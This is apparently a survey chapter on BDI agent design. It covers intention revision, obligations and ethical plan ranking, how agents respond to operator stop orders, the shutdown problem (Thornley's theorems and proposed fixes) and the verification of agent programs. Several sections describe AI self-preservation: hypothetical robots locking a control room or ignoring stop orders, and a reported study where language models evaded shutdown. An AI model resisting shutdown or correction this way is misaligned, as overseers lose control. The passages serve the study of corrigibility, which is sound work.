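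Finding the best set is also hard. Grant and colleagues prove that checking whether a better set exists is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case. With 30 candidate intentions, there are more than a billion possible sets. Searching for the best one therefore brings back the heavy computation that intentions were supposed to avoid.

The two approaches also differ on whether an order can change what an agent believes. Suppose the traveler thinks he already has a birthday present for his son, and his wife tells him to buy one. Under one of Grant and colleagues' postulates, he stops believing he has a present, on the assumption that she knows better. Van Zee and colleagues never let a new intention change a strong belief. Deferring to an order makes sense if the person giving it is better informed, but it allows a mistaken order to replace a true belief with a false one.

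### GROVE and unfinished plans

In Grant and colleagues' model, each intended action is a single unit, so the agent can't represent a plan that it has half finished. Leask's model, GROVE, keeps track of individual steps. In each cycle, after updating its beliefs and goals, the agent does the following:

1. It expands each goal into every complete sequence of actions that its plan library offers for achieving it.
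2. It interleaves the sequences for different goals in every possible order, and discards any result in which one step ruins the precondition of a later one.
3. It compares these with a history of what it has already done, to find what would remain to be done in each case.
4. It takes the first step of the most preferred remainder that it can carry out, and adds that step to the history.

The agent's intentions are the goals it would achieve in all of its most preferred futures. Leask proves that a GROVE agent satisfies Grant and colleagues' conditions if it ranks futures by benefit.

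Suppose the traveler follows GROVE and ranks futures this way. If he is still at home when he hears about the weather, no future he can carry out includes the flight. Taking the taxi and eating at the airport would lose him 20, while eating at home would gain him 15, so he eats at home, as he would under Grant and colleagues' rule.

Now suppose he hears the news just after the taxi has dropped him at the airport. He has already taken the ride, so only the remaining costs count. The taxi accounted for 50 of the combined cost of 90, which leaves 40 for the meal. The meal is worth 70, so staying for it gains him 30, compared with 15 for take-out food. He has to get home either way, so the trip back doesn't affect the choice, and he stays to eat.

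Grant and colleagues' traveler would also stay, because he now believes he is at the airport and no longer has to pay for the taxi. The models differ when a plan stops partway through. If the ride and the meal formed one complex action, Grant and colleagues' model could not represent that he had finished half of it.

Harland and colleagues' model has a related problem. Leask considers a two-step plan whose second step becomes impossible after the agent has done the first. An agent in Harland and colleagues' model drops the goal, and if it adopts the goal again later, it has to start from the beginning. A GROVE agent can continue from the second step. If the ramp closed after the delivery robot had loaded its parcel, the robot could set off without reloading once the ramp reopened. If the parcel had fallen off in the meantime, the robot could no longer hand it over, so it would choose a sequence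 that began with loading.

GROVE also keeps goals that the agent isn't currently pursuing, so the woman who cancelled her dentist appointment to save her meal would reconsider the appointment once the film had replaced the meal. GROVE doesn't yet include abort methods, which Leask leaves to future work. If a recipient cancelled a delivery, the parcel would therefore stay on board unless returning it was one of the robot's goals.

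The three models compare as follows:

| Model | Which intentions survive | What happens to expectations that depended on a dropped intention |
|---|---|---|
| van Zee and colleagues | A coherent set to which the agent can't add back anything it dropped | They go, unless something else supports them |
| Grant and colleagues | A set with the highest benefit, with ties going to the one closest to the old set | The model doesn't store beliefs about future results, so no belief goes |
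| GROVE | The goals achieved in all of the most preferred futures | The agent predicts results separately for each possible future, so they go when it discards that future |

The second column leaves the agent some choice, since P5 doesn't require it to keep the largest number of intentions. If a robot's battery has enough charge for one heavy crate or for two letters, but not for the crate and a letter, P5 allows either choice. The designer has to supply a rule for choosing. Grant and colleagues' agent would keep the letters only if they were worth at least as much as the crate after costs.

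The third column matters most when an agent has built other plans on an expectation. Suppose the delivery robot agreed to collect mail upstairs because it expected to be there already with the parcel. If it abandons the delivery, van Zee and colleagues' database removes the belief that the robot will be upstairs, but keeps the intention to collect the mail if the robot could still get there another way. The planner then has to find a route.

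GROVE's main difficulty is the number of futures it has to consider. Three plans of five steps each can be interleaved in 756,756 ways, and four such plans in almost 12 billion, even if each goal has only one plan. Leask therefore proposes a version that examines only a sample. If an agent drew 300 workable futures at random, it would have about a 95% chance of including one from the best 1%. But many random interleavings aren't workable, so the agent may have to draw far more than 300 to get 300 workable ones.

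Even with sampling, a GROVE agent searches for the best future again in every cycle. Its behavior is fairly stable because finishing a job it has started usually takes less effort than beginning another. But it switches if a slightly better option appears, because it has no filter to keep that option out of deliberation. A designer could avoid most of these searches by adding the kind of trigger that helped bold agents in Tileworld, so that the agent searches again only when a step fails or a belief behind its chosen sequence changes.

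## Where goals and values enter, and how the agent responds to correction

The rules for revising intentions determine which goals an agent keeps, but they include no test of whether a goal was worth having. In a typical BDI program, the programmer writes some goals into the starting state, and the agent acquires others when an event triggers a plan or when someone makes a request. A bad goal can be achievable and consistent with the agent's other goals, so nothing in the architecture rules it out.

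If a thief asks the delivery robot to bring a box of laptops from the mailroom to the loading dock, the request triggers the same plan as any other delivery request. If the lift is broken, the robot takes the ramp, and if it has to suspend the trip, it resumes later. This persistence is useful for honest deliveries, but it also makes the theft more likely to succeed.

Designers could add their values to the agent's desires, as Agiollo and Omicini do. But the agent weighs its desires against each other when it deliberates, so a strong desire to finish quickly could outweigh a desire not to help thieves. Some researchers have therefore given values a separate place in the architecture.

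### Obligations as a fourth component

*The BOID Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001) adds obligations to beliefs, intentions and desires. An obligation is a motive that comes from outside the agent, such as a law or a promise. The main problem for such an agent is what to do when the four components conflict. In one example, someone is obliged to visit his mother-in-law this weekend but already intends to go to a conference.

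The solution is to give the components a fixed order of priority. Each component is a set of if-then rules. The agent starts with what it observes and applies its belief rules until they add nothing new. It then applies one rule from the component with the next highest priority, returns to its belief rules to work out the consequences, and continues until no rule in any component applies. A rule can't apply if its conclusion contradicts something the agent has already accepted, so earlier conclusions take precedence.

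Beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires can be ordered in 24 ways, but Broersen and colleagues consider only the six that put beliefs first, because an agent that puts desires before beliefs is prone to wishful thinking. They name each order by its initials, so a BIOD agent puts beliefs first, then intentions, obligations and desires. An agent is *social* if it puts obligations before desires and *selfish* if it does the reverse.

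In one example, an agent intends to go to a conference and wants a good hotel, but it is obliged not to spend too much, and a secretary has already booked an expensive flight. A BIOD agent applies the obligation before the desire and ends up in a cheap hotel, while a BIDO agent gets the good one. However, a priority order settles only the conflicts that follow from the agent's beliefs, and no rule in the example states that an expensive flight and a good hotel together cost too much. Under the paper's definition, the BIDO agent could therefore also accept the obligation and expect to stay within a budget it was about to exceed.

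### Choosing the least serious violation

Obligations can also conflict, so that every option breaks one. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) deal with this by having a BDI agent rank its plans ethically. An earlier paper by the same group, *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, gives the details. The designers list what the agent should avoid in each situation and rank these violations by seriousness. The agent prefers the plan whose worst risked violation is least serious. If two plans tie, it prefers the one that risks fewer violations at that rank, then compares lower ranks if necessary.

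In the paper's main example, an unmanned aircraft is lining up for take-off when its brakes fail, and a manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead. Runway lights stand on both sides, and an airport worker has strayed onto the area to the right. A route planner proposes three routes and lists what each one puts at risk, with rank 4 being the most serious.

| Route | What the planner says is at risk | Worst rank |
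|---|---|---|
| Turn left | The unmanned aircraft (1), runway lights (2) | 2 |
| Turn right | The unmanned aircraft (1), a person (3) | 3 |
| Go straight on | A manned aircraft (4) | 4 |

The agent turns left. A system that simply vetoed every plan with a violation would have had no plan left.

A BOID agent can reach the same answer. Suppose it has obligations to avoid the manned aircraft, the worker and the lights, in that order of priority. It also has an earlier intention to go straight and a desire to stay undamaged. If obligations come before intentions, the obligation to avoid the manned aircraft rules out going straight, and the obligation to avoid the worker rules out turning right. The agent's beliefs then imply that it must turn left and risk hitting the lights. The remaining obligation, the intention and the desire all conflict with this, so none of them applies.

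If intentions come before obligations, the agent accepts "go straight on" first and heads for the manned aircraft. This BIOD agent still counts as social because its obligations come before its desires. Broersen and colleagues put intentions early to keep behavior stable, but they allow a different order when something calls for reconsideration. The agent would therefore need a reliable trigger for reconsideration, like IRMA's filter override, to avoid the crash.

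The order of the obligations matters too. If avoiding the lights ranked above avoiding the worker, the agent would go straight on even with obligations ahead of intentions. The two methods can also disagree when violations are equally serious. Dennis and colleagues' agent counts them, whereas a BOID agent with a strict order fulfills the highest-ranked obligation even if that means breaking two others.

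Neither method considers how likely or how severe a violation is. A plan with a one-in-a-million chance of scraping the manned aircraft would rank below one that was certain to destroy the unmanned aircraft and a row of lights. Both methods also depend on accurate predictions. The planner's entry for the right turn omits the lights, although that side has lights too. The omission makes no difference here, but if the planner had also missed the worker, turning right would have looked like the most ethical choice.

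Another limitation is that the agent ranks plans only when its ordinary ones have run out or failed. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) explains that the design relies on the assumption that normal operation is ethical because the designers have tested or verified it. A delivery robot with this design would never rank its plan for delivering the stolen laptops, because the ordinary delivery plan works. Ranking every plan would help only if someone had listed theft as a violation and the robot could recognize a theft.

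Both designs also leave the choice of values to people. Dennis and Fisher point out that nobody has established which moral values are key or how to decide between competing ethical rules. *Formal Raising* (2026), which builds on this work, makes the priorities configurable and has the system explain how it resolved a conflict. If the designers choose the wrong priorities, someone has to be able to correct the agent while it is running.

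### What an operator's correction does

Suppose an operator discovers the theft while the robot is on the ramp and tells it to stop. Rao and Georgeff's commitment axioms don't mention operators, but they imply how each kind of agent would respond. The rest of this subsection is a derivation from those axioms, not a result that Rao and Georgeff report.

A blindly committed robot ignores the order to stop. It keeps its intention until it believes it has succeeded, and the order gives it no reason to believe that. The operator could stop it by deceiving it into believing that the laptops had already arrived.

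A single-minded robot yields only if the order changes what it believes is possible. If it expects the operator to carry it back to the mailroom and sees no way to avoid this, it no longer believes it can make the delivery, and it drops the intention. If it thinks it could get past the operator, the delivery still happens in at least one future it considers possible, so it keeps going. The robot therefore responds to the operator's ability to block the ramp, regardless of the operator's authority.

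An open-minded robot gives up its intention to make the delivery if the delivery is no longer one of its goals. An operator would want this response, but the axiom doesn't specify what makes the robot drop a goal. An order to stop, by itself, only gives the robot a new belief, that the operator wants it to stop. The robot could hold this belief, keep its goal and drive on to the loading dock without violating the axiom.

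The operator must therefore be able to change the goal. The designer can write a plan that deletes the goal whenever a stop order arrives, and make sure the agent handles this event before any others in the queue. Alternatively, the designer can use Cohen and Levesque's relativised goal and make the reason for each delivery "the operator still wants this". Their definition permits the robot to drop the goal when the reason no longer holds but doesn't require it, so the designer has to add a rule that does. In either case, the robot also has to check who sent the order, or the thief could cancel legitimate deliveries.

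In BOID, an order to stop would be an obligation. An agent that puts obligations before intentions would obey it, while one that puts intentions first would finish the delivery unless something made it reconsider.

Correcting a method can be harder than cancelling a goal. Rao and Georgeff suggested an agent that is open-minded about ends and single-minded about means. If the operator told such a robot to continue the delivery but avoid the ramp because its surface was wearing out, the robot would still use the ramp as long as it believed the ramp would get it there. Operators need to be able to change intentions at every level of the stack, and the robot still has to clean up after any intention it abandons.

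### Whether commitment gives an agent reason to resist shutdown

Shutdown is the most drastic correction because it ends every plan at once. An agent committed to a delivery might treat shutdown as an obstacle. If a robot built on IRMA believes that the operator is about to switch it off, and knows that it could lock the control room door, its opportunity analyser or means-end reasoner could propose locking it.

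A BDI agent can resist shutdown only if its program can construct a way to do so. If an AgentSpeak robot has no plans involving the control room in its library, it won't lock the control room door to prevent shutdown, however committed it is to its goal. The risk appears when designers add a planner that can combine any of the robot's actions and give the robot beliefs about its own off switch.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes a general argument that agents tend to avoid states they can't leave, such as permanent shutdown, because those states close off later options. The argument applies equally to an agent that has no intentions and maximises expected utility at every step, so the motive to avoid shutdown doesn't come from commitment. Commitment adds persistence, since a committed agent may keep protecting its plan after the reasons for the plan have gone.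 However, an intention to deliver one parcel ends when the parcel arrives, whereas an agent with an open-ended goal always has more to lose from shutdown.

Experiments with language models support the view that having a task is enough to make an agent resist shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses a study in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of math problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of them, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced this rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over any other instruction reduced its rate to 2%. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behavior in three leading models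 by also explaining how to comply. These results suggest that much of the resistance came from unclear instructions about whether finishing the task or allowing shutdown took priority.

A BDI designer could make that priority explicit by giving the agent a standing intention to remain open to shutdown. The compatibility filter would then discard the option of locking the control room, and the agent would never weigh the door against the delivery. For this to work, the designer has to deal with several features of the architecture that would weaken it:

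- The filter override could let the option through if locking the door promised a large enough benefit. The standing intention therefore needs an exemption from the override.
- A cheap filter could block "lock the control room" and miss "ask another robot to park in front of the control room".
- The agent could drop the intention, and under Rao and Georgeff's axiom of no infinite deferral it eventually must. The designer has to make an exception to that axiom and stop the agent from revising this intention by itself.

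The intention must also be worded as an intention to shut down if an authorized person asks. If the agent simply intended to be shut down, it would use means-end reasoning to bring the shutdown about. With the conditional wording, means-end reasoning can be helpful. For example, the agent might propose repairing a broken off switch.

The filter therefore gives the architecture an advantage against tricks its designers foresee, but if the agent can invent new tricks, the filter helps only when it can detect them.

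### Thornley's theorems

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asks the same question about agents in general. The problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems which suggest that agents meeting some ordinary-looking conditions will often try to influence whether the button is pressed.

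The theorems are about *trajectories*, which are complete sequences of states and actions, and *lotteries*, which assign probabilities to trajectories according to the agent's beliefs. In the basic situation, the agent can leave the button alone, try to stop someone from pressing it, or try to get someone to press it. Its choice changes only the probability that the button is pressed.

The First Theorem shows that, under six conditions, an agent will reliably try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will reliably try to cause the pressing if it prefers what it expects with the button pressed.

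The Second Theorem implies that useful agents will usually have a preference about when they are shut down. If three conditions hold, an agent with no preference between two lotteries X and Y will prefer anything better than X to Y, and prefer Y to anything worse than X. Thornley's example is an agent that discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short life or a long one, and always prefers more facts to fewer in lives of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. The agent can lack a preference in at most six of them, so in at least 30 it will care about when it is shut down.

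**The Third Theorem** is about what an agent will pay. It represents a trajectory by how much the agent achieves at each step. An agent is *patient* in a particular case if it would give up an amount *e* now for a larger amount *ke* later, and would refuse an extra *e* now if it cost a larger amount *le* later:

```
⟨a, i − e, b, j + ke, c⟩   is better than   ⟨a, i, b, j, c⟩
⟨a, i, b, j, c⟩            is better than   ⟨a, i + e, b, j − le, c⟩
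```

Here *i* and *j* are achievements at single steps, and *a*, *b* and *c* stand for whatever happens before, between and after them. Under four further conditions, at least one of the following is then true:

```
⟨a, i − e, b, j + ke, c⟩   is better than   ⟨a, i, b, shutdown⟩
⟨a, i, b, shutdown⟩        is better than   ⟨a, i + e, b, j − le, c⟩
```

The agent will therefore give something up either to prevent shutdown or to cause it. For example, an agent that would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first will give up those 50 facts to prevent a shutdown at the second step. The more patient an agent is, the more it will give up.

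Thornley intends the conditions as a list of places to look for a solution, since a safe agent has to violate at least one of them. BDI agents differ in which ones they meet:

| Condition | What it requires | Theorems | Does a BDI agent meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | The preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available | All three | Usually; Jason's default takes the earlier plan whatever else applies |
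| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | All three | Yes, if it ranks options by a score, but a margin for reconsidering can break it |
| Completeness | The agent can rank any two lotteries or is exactly indifferent between them | Second, Third | Only if the designer supplies a ranking of everything |
| Backward Induction | The agent predicts its next choice and takes it into account now | First | Only with a planner |
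| Better Chances | The agent prefers A to B exactly when it prefers a higher chance of A instead of B | First | Only if it reasons with probabilities |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Moving probability between equally good outcomes makes no difference | First | Only if it reasons with probabilities |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | The agent doesn't care in itself whether it has interfered with the button | First | Yes, unless it has a rule against interfering |
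| Pareto Indifference | Only the achievement at each step and the time of shutdown matter | Third | Only if it measures achievement this way |
| Patience | The agent will accept less now for enough more later | Third | In many cases; it loads a parcel now to deliver it later |

The First Theorem doesn't apply to the simple delivery robot because the robot doesn't predict its own choices or calculate probabilities. Thornley finds it hard to see how an agent that can't think one step ahead could be useful. The delivery robot is useful because a programmer thought ahead and wrote the results into its plans. But each improvement described in earlier sections, such as a planner, probabilistic beliefs or a measure of benefit, brings the agent closer to meeting the theorem's conditions, so the architecture is safest in this respect when it is least capable.

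A margin for reconsidering can make an agent's preferences intransitive or incomplete. Suppose an agent switches targets only for a gain of more than 3 points. It won't switch from a 6-point target to an 8-point one, or from 8 to 10, but it will switch from 6 to 10. This violates Transitivity if staying put counts as indifference, or Completeness if it counts as having no ranking. Such an agent would leave the button alone as long as interfering gained it no more than 3 points, but a larger gain would make it deliberate about the button again.

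The standing intention to accept shutdown violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation. Thornley doubts that training can produce a reliable aversion to manipulating the button. The agent might learn to avoid only the tricks it was trained on, and no one could check that the aversion was strong enough to withstand an unusually attractive opportunity. Writing the rule into a BDI agent removes much of the worry about strength, because the designer can exempt the rule from the override. The worry about generality remains, since Thornley's list of possible tricks includes misleading arguments, decoy buttons and copies of the agent that don't respond to the button.

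Thorstad objects that the First Theorem describes agents nobody has yet asked to shut down. His dog prefers to eat what it finds on a walk, but prefers to drop it when told to. Similarly, a request to shut down can change what an agent prefers, either because the request is evidence that carrying on would be dangerous or because the agent cares about respecting people's wishes. This fits an open-minded BDI agent well, since its goals respond to orders. But if the preference appears only after the request, it gives the agent no reason to let anyone make the request. Thorstad's reply would have to rely on the agent's concern for people's wishes, which a designer can't take for granted.

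### Three proposed answers

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes giving an agent shutdown as its only final goal. The designers would block the agent's access to its off switch and remove the obstacle once the agent had done some useful work. In BDI terms, the agent would desire shutdown and intend the work as a means to it. The obstacle also works as a tripwire. If the designers lock the switch in a safe that only a skilled hacker could open, an agent that learns to hack will use the skill to shut itself down.

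This abandons Thornley's requirement that the agent not try to cause its own shutdown, and the main objection is that the agent will manipulate people into pressing the button. A delivery robot might find that it gets switched off sooner if it drops parcels than if it delivers them. Goldstein and Robinson answer that designers could respond to misbehavior with a slow shutdown, which leaves the agent too little computing power to cause trouble, and could adjust the obstacle after each failure. That answer is reasonable if the failures are harmless, but an agent could discover that the quickest way to be switched off is to do serious damage. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) raises the opposite concern, that an agent which can reach its switch will shut down instead of working. Goldstein and Robinson concede that the agent may resist attempts to remove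 its shutdown goal, so it would accept being switched off but might not accept every other correction.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, specify how the agent and its overseer should behave together, and leave open what the agent wants. Their standard, *shutdown instructability*, has three parts. H = 0 means that the human asks for shutdown, S = 0 means that the agent and anything it has created have shut down, and U is the outcome's value to the human, with zero as a neutral level:

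```
Obedience:  P( S = 0 | do(H = 0) ) = 1
Vigilance:  if E[U | information] < E[U with S = 0 | information], then H = 0
Caution:    E[U with S = 0] ≥ 0
```

Obedience means the agent always shuts down on request. Vigilance means the human, given the information available, requests shutdown whenever letting the agent continue would be worse. Caution means shutting the agent down would do no harm on average. Without caution, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable, for example by becoming the only one able to open the mailroom.

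Carey and Everitt prove that an agent meeting this standard benefits the human on average. Whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, a vigilant human asks the agent to stop, and it does. Its results are therefore at least as good as if it always stopped, and the caution requirement ensures that always stopping is no worse than neutral. The standard fits a BDI agent fairly well, because a stop order that deletes its goals makes it obedient, and good abort methods help with caution.

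Vigilance is the hard part because the agent has to make sure that the human notices every case where it should stop, which calls for constant supervision. Both vigilance and caution are also defined in terms of what the human really values. Carey and Everitt point out that if designers could write those values down, they could have the agent pursue them directly, and shutdown orders would be much less useful. They suggest approximations, such as training agents to explain the consequences of their plans and to prefer actions with small or reversible effects, but the proof no longer guarantees a good result when approximations are used.

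Thornley later proposes giving up Completeness. The agent has preferences between trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths, a condition called POST (Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories). It would rather deliver ten parcels than nine before noon, but has no preference between nine parcels before noon and fifty by evening. The aim is an agent that works well for as long as it runs and won't give up anything to run longer. An agent with a margin for reconsidering ignores small differences, whereas an agent that satisfies POST ignores differences of any size if the lengths differ.

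Thorstad reports that Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents under this condition to collect coins in small grid worlds. The agents came close to the best possible score for each length of game, and chose almost evenly between the lengths. Thorstad objects that this neutrality makes the agents perform worse. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short game or 100 in a long one. An ordinary agent chooses the long game, but a neutral one chooses each half the time and averages 50.5 coins. The loss grows without limit as coins are added to the long game. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness leaves this loss out.

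The loss would be small for a delivery robot whose operators decide how long it runs. But if a flat battery counted as shutdown, a robot that was neutral about shutdown would have no reason to recharge for later deliveries, and its operators would have to schedule charging.

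## Testing, verifying and explaining the agent's decisions

A designer can write a rule that a stop order deletes the delivery robot's goals, but someone still has to check that the program follows this rule in every situation. Supporters of BDI designs argue that explicit beliefs, goals and intentions make such checks easier. For example, an engineer can require that the robot never intend to go to the loading dock while it believes an operator has told it to stop, and can look up the belief and the intention in the program's memory. A neural network that turns camera images directly into motor commands has no such entries. The argument is stronger for proofs and explanations than for ordinary testing.

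### How many behaviors there are to test

Winikoff and Cranefield (2014), in *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*, counted the runs that a BDI program can produce. They treated the program as a tree in which each goal has alternative plans and each plan has subgoals. The agent needs only one plan to achieve a goal, so the number of ways to achieve the goal is the sum of the number of ways to carry out each plan. A plan requires all its subgoals, so the number of ways to carry it out is the product of the number of ways to achieve each subgoal.

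Suppose there are three levels of goals and every goal has two plans. Each plan has two subgoals, except at the bottom level, where each plan is a single action. A goal at the bottom can succeed in 2 ways. A plan with two such subgoals can succeed in 2 × 2 = 4 ways, so a goal with two such plans can succeed in 8 ways. By the same calculation, a goal at the top level can succeed in 2 × 8 × 8 = 128 ways.

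This leaves out failure handling, in which the agent tries another plan for the same goal. If a goal has two plans that consist of the single actions *a* and *b*, there are six possible runs:

- *a* works
- *a* fails, then *b* works
- *a* fails, then *b* fails
- *b* works
- *b* fails, then *a* works
- *b* fails, then *a* fails

The goal succeeds in four of these runs and fails in two. In general, if each of the two plans can succeed in *s* ways and fail in *f* ways, the goal can succeed in 2*s*(1 + *f*) ways and fail in 2*f*² ways. The number of ways the goal can succeed therefore increases with the number of ways each plan can fail.

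Winikoff and Cranefield also put an action before, between and after the subgoals of each higher-level plan. A second-level plan can then succeed in 4 × 4 = 16 ways and fail in 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 ways, where each term counts the failures at one of its five steps. The goal above it can succeed in 2 × 16 × 32 = 1,024 ways and fail in 2 × 31² = 1,922 ways.

| Levels of goals | Successful runs without failure handling | Failed runs without it | Successful runs with failure handling | Failed runs with it |
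|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 26 | 1,024 | 1,922 |
| 3 | 128 | 614 | 6,332,669,231,104 | About 18 trillion |

The three-level program contains only 62 actions, but testing every possible run once would take more than nine months at a million tests a second. An ordinary program with 62 statements and no loops has at most about 7 billion paths, and usually far fewer.

Real programs are less regular than these trees. The count also assumes that every plan is applicable, whereas the delivery robot's plans for the lift and the ramp have opposite conditions. But Winikoff and Cranefield also found large numbers of runs in a real case, a 57-goal business workflow at the carmaker Daimler. Without failure handling, it had 294,912 successful runs. With failure handling, it had about a trillion if each plan contained one action, and about 3 × 10²⁰ if each contained four.

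Removing failure handling would make the agent easier to test but much less reliable. Suppose every goal has three plans, every plan has three subgoals, and each action has a 5% chance of failing. With three levels of goals, the agent fails 72% of the time without failure handling and only 0.8% of the time with it. This calculation assumes that failures are independent, so it is too optimistic if one power cut stops both the lift and the automatic door to the ramp. The low failure rate also makes failed runs hard to test, because random tests seldom produce them.

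Covering every possible run is a very strict standard. *BDI Agent Testability Revisited* (Winikoff, 2017) uses a much weaker one, which requires the tests to take every branch in the program at least once. The table compares the two standards for four programs. The last column gives the most tests an ordinary program of the same size could need to cover every branch, if 1% of its statements handle errors.

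| Actions in the BDI program | Possible runs | Tests needed to cover every branch | Maximum for an ordinary program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 2.5 × 10¹³ | 141 | 122 |
| 363 | 3.6 × 10¹⁰⁷ | 6,391 | 1,801 |
| 776 | 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ | 1,585 | 6,940 |
| 627 | 1.1 × 10¹⁸⁵ | 10,777 | 4,362 |

If the standard is branch coverage, testing a BDI program is feasible, though usually still harder than testing an ordinary one. Turning off failure handling no longer makes testing much easier. However, software engineers generally regard branch coverage as a minimum. It can miss errors that depend on what the agent did earlier, which matters for BDI agents because one that tries a second plan has already changed the world with its first.

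### Searching every run for a violation

In *model checking*, a computer searches all possible runs of a system for one that breaks a stated property. If it finds none, it has proved that the property holds. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) applied this method to BDI programs with a tool called AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder).

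AJPF runs the agent's actual code. When the agent reads its sensors, AJPF supplies one possible combination of inputs, follows the run from there, and later returns to try the other combinations. If two runs lead to the same state, AJPF explores what follows only once, so it can cover far more runs than testing them one by one.

Engineers write the properties in a logic with symbols for what the agent believes (B), intends (I) and has just done (A). AJPF counts an agent as intending something if it has the goal and has selected a plan for it. One property that Dennis and colleagues proved concerns a car with adaptive cruise control:

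□(A_car accelerate → B_car safe)

The property means that whenever the car's latest action was to accelerate, the car believes it is a safe distance from the vehicle in front. The program has four yes-or-no inputs: whether the distance is safe, whether the car is at the speed limit, whether the driver is accelerating, and whether the driver is braking. These give 16 combinations, including those in which the driver presses both pedals.

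A similar check would expose a mistake in the delivery robot's program. The robot should never ride the lift while believing it is blocked:

□(A_robot ride_lift → ¬B_robot blocked(lift))

The property can fail, even though the plan for riding the lift applies only when the robot doesn't believe the lift is blocked. Suppose the robot has just learned that a corridor is blocked. In one cycle, it adopts the plan to ride the lift and uses its one action to report the corridor. Then the lift breaks down. In the next cycle, the robot updates its beliefs but doesn't check the plan's condition again, so it tries to ride a lift that it believes is blocked.

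Tests could cover a working lift, a blocked lift and a blocked corridor without producing this sequence. A programmer who knows about it could fix it by having the robot take the first step of a plan in the same cycle it adopts the plan.

Dennis and colleagues found mistakes of this sort in a program for controlling satellites. Each satellite had to take up a position in a formation and switch to a spare if a fuel line ruptured. The developers had already tested the program in simulation, where a "gremlin" agent caused hardware faults, and on physical test satellites, which they could push off course. Model checking still revealed cases that the program didn't handle, such as a thruster breaking again after the agent had repaired it. The developers added plans for these cases.

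The search took much longer when more things could go wrong:

| Thrusters that could fail | Property proved, given some assumptions about the hardware | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The agent eventually believes it is holding its position | 33 | 10 seconds |
| One | The same | 2,890 | 7 minutes |
| Any of three | The agent eventually believes that it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken | 16,609 | 1 hour 19 minutes |

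When all three thrusters could fail, the search needed to check the stronger property was too large to finish in a reasonable time. The run times are for a laptop of the period, and a modern computer would be faster, but each additional yes-or-no input can still double the number of combinations at every step. The same group later verified the aircraft agent that ranks its plans ethically.

### What the proof takes for granted

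If the cruise-control sensor wrongly reports a safe gap, the car can accelerate into the vehicle in front without violating the verified property. The proof shows only that the car chooses properly given its beliefs, which may be false.

Dennis and colleagues restrict their proofs in this way because a proof about the physical world needs a model of that world, and the assumptions in such a model can be hard to find. They prefer to prove what the agent does with any information it might receive, and then state each assumption about the world separately.

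Their example is a robot that searches a three-by-three grid for a person buried in rubble. AJPF proved that if the robot never believes it sees the person, it eventually believes it has visited every square. To conclude that the robot will find the person, they had to add three assumptions:

- The robot believes it sees the person exactly when they are in the same square.
- The robot is always in the square where it believes it is.
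- The person doesn't move.

A proof that a search robot will find a person might assume that the camera detects anyone in view, the wheels move the robot as commanded, and the person stays still. Without the last assumption the proof fails, because the person could move into a square that the robot has already searched. Rao and Georgeff's theorem about commitment and success instead assumes that the agent's beliefs are true. The list of specific assumptions is more useful to an engineer, who can test the camera and the wheels separately and see that the result doesn't apply to someone who can crawl.

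Engineers can also combine proofs about different parts of a system. Other researchers had proved that cars avoid collisions if they accelerate only when a certain formula gives a safe distance. Together with the AJPF result, this proof covers both the car's motion and its decisions, provided the car calculates the formula correctly. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022) divides a robot in a similar way. The component that makes high-level decisions has a contract listing what it guarantees, and AJPF checks the agent program against that contract.

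### Agents with learned parts

Assumptions about beliefs are harder to justify when the beliefs come from a learned component. In the satellite program, engineers could read the hand-written rule that turned measurements such as fuel pressure into beliefs such as "this thruster is broken". They have no such rule to read when a neural network classifies the ramp as clear or blocked from images.

AJPF can still check the robot's decisions by trying both of the network's possible answers. But a measured error rate has to replace the assumption that the ramp is clear whenever the robot believes it is. If the network is wrong 2% of the time and its errors are independent, a robot that relies on it 50 times has a 64% chance of acting on at least one false belief. Dennis and colleagues wanted to extend their method to include such rates, so that it could show, for example, how often an agent avoids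 bad states if its sensors are right 98% of the time.

If a language model writes a new plan while the robot is working, the robot is no longer running the program that AJPF checked. Dennis and colleagues suggest that the agent could itself check whether a new plan violates its safety constraints. The check would have to be much faster than the satellite proofs, because a robot waiting beside a broken lift can't take an hour to check its next plan.

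*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends that robots in such environments use a BDI agent for the main decisions, partly because AJPF can check the agent's code in advance without slowing the robot down. It also proposes translating the properties AJPF checks into ordinary language, so that people without training in logic can judge whether they match what the system is supposed to do. One example property is that the agent will "eventually believe that it has reached the goal location". A robot with a faulty position estimate could satisfy this in the wrong room, so the translation has to make clear that the property concerns a belief.

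### Explaining a choice

Proofs help engineers before a robot is put to work, but the people around it may want to know why it took a particular action. In *Why Bad Coffee?*, Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues argue that BDI agents should explain their actions as people do, in terms of beliefs, desires and *valuings*, which are preferences for one option over another.

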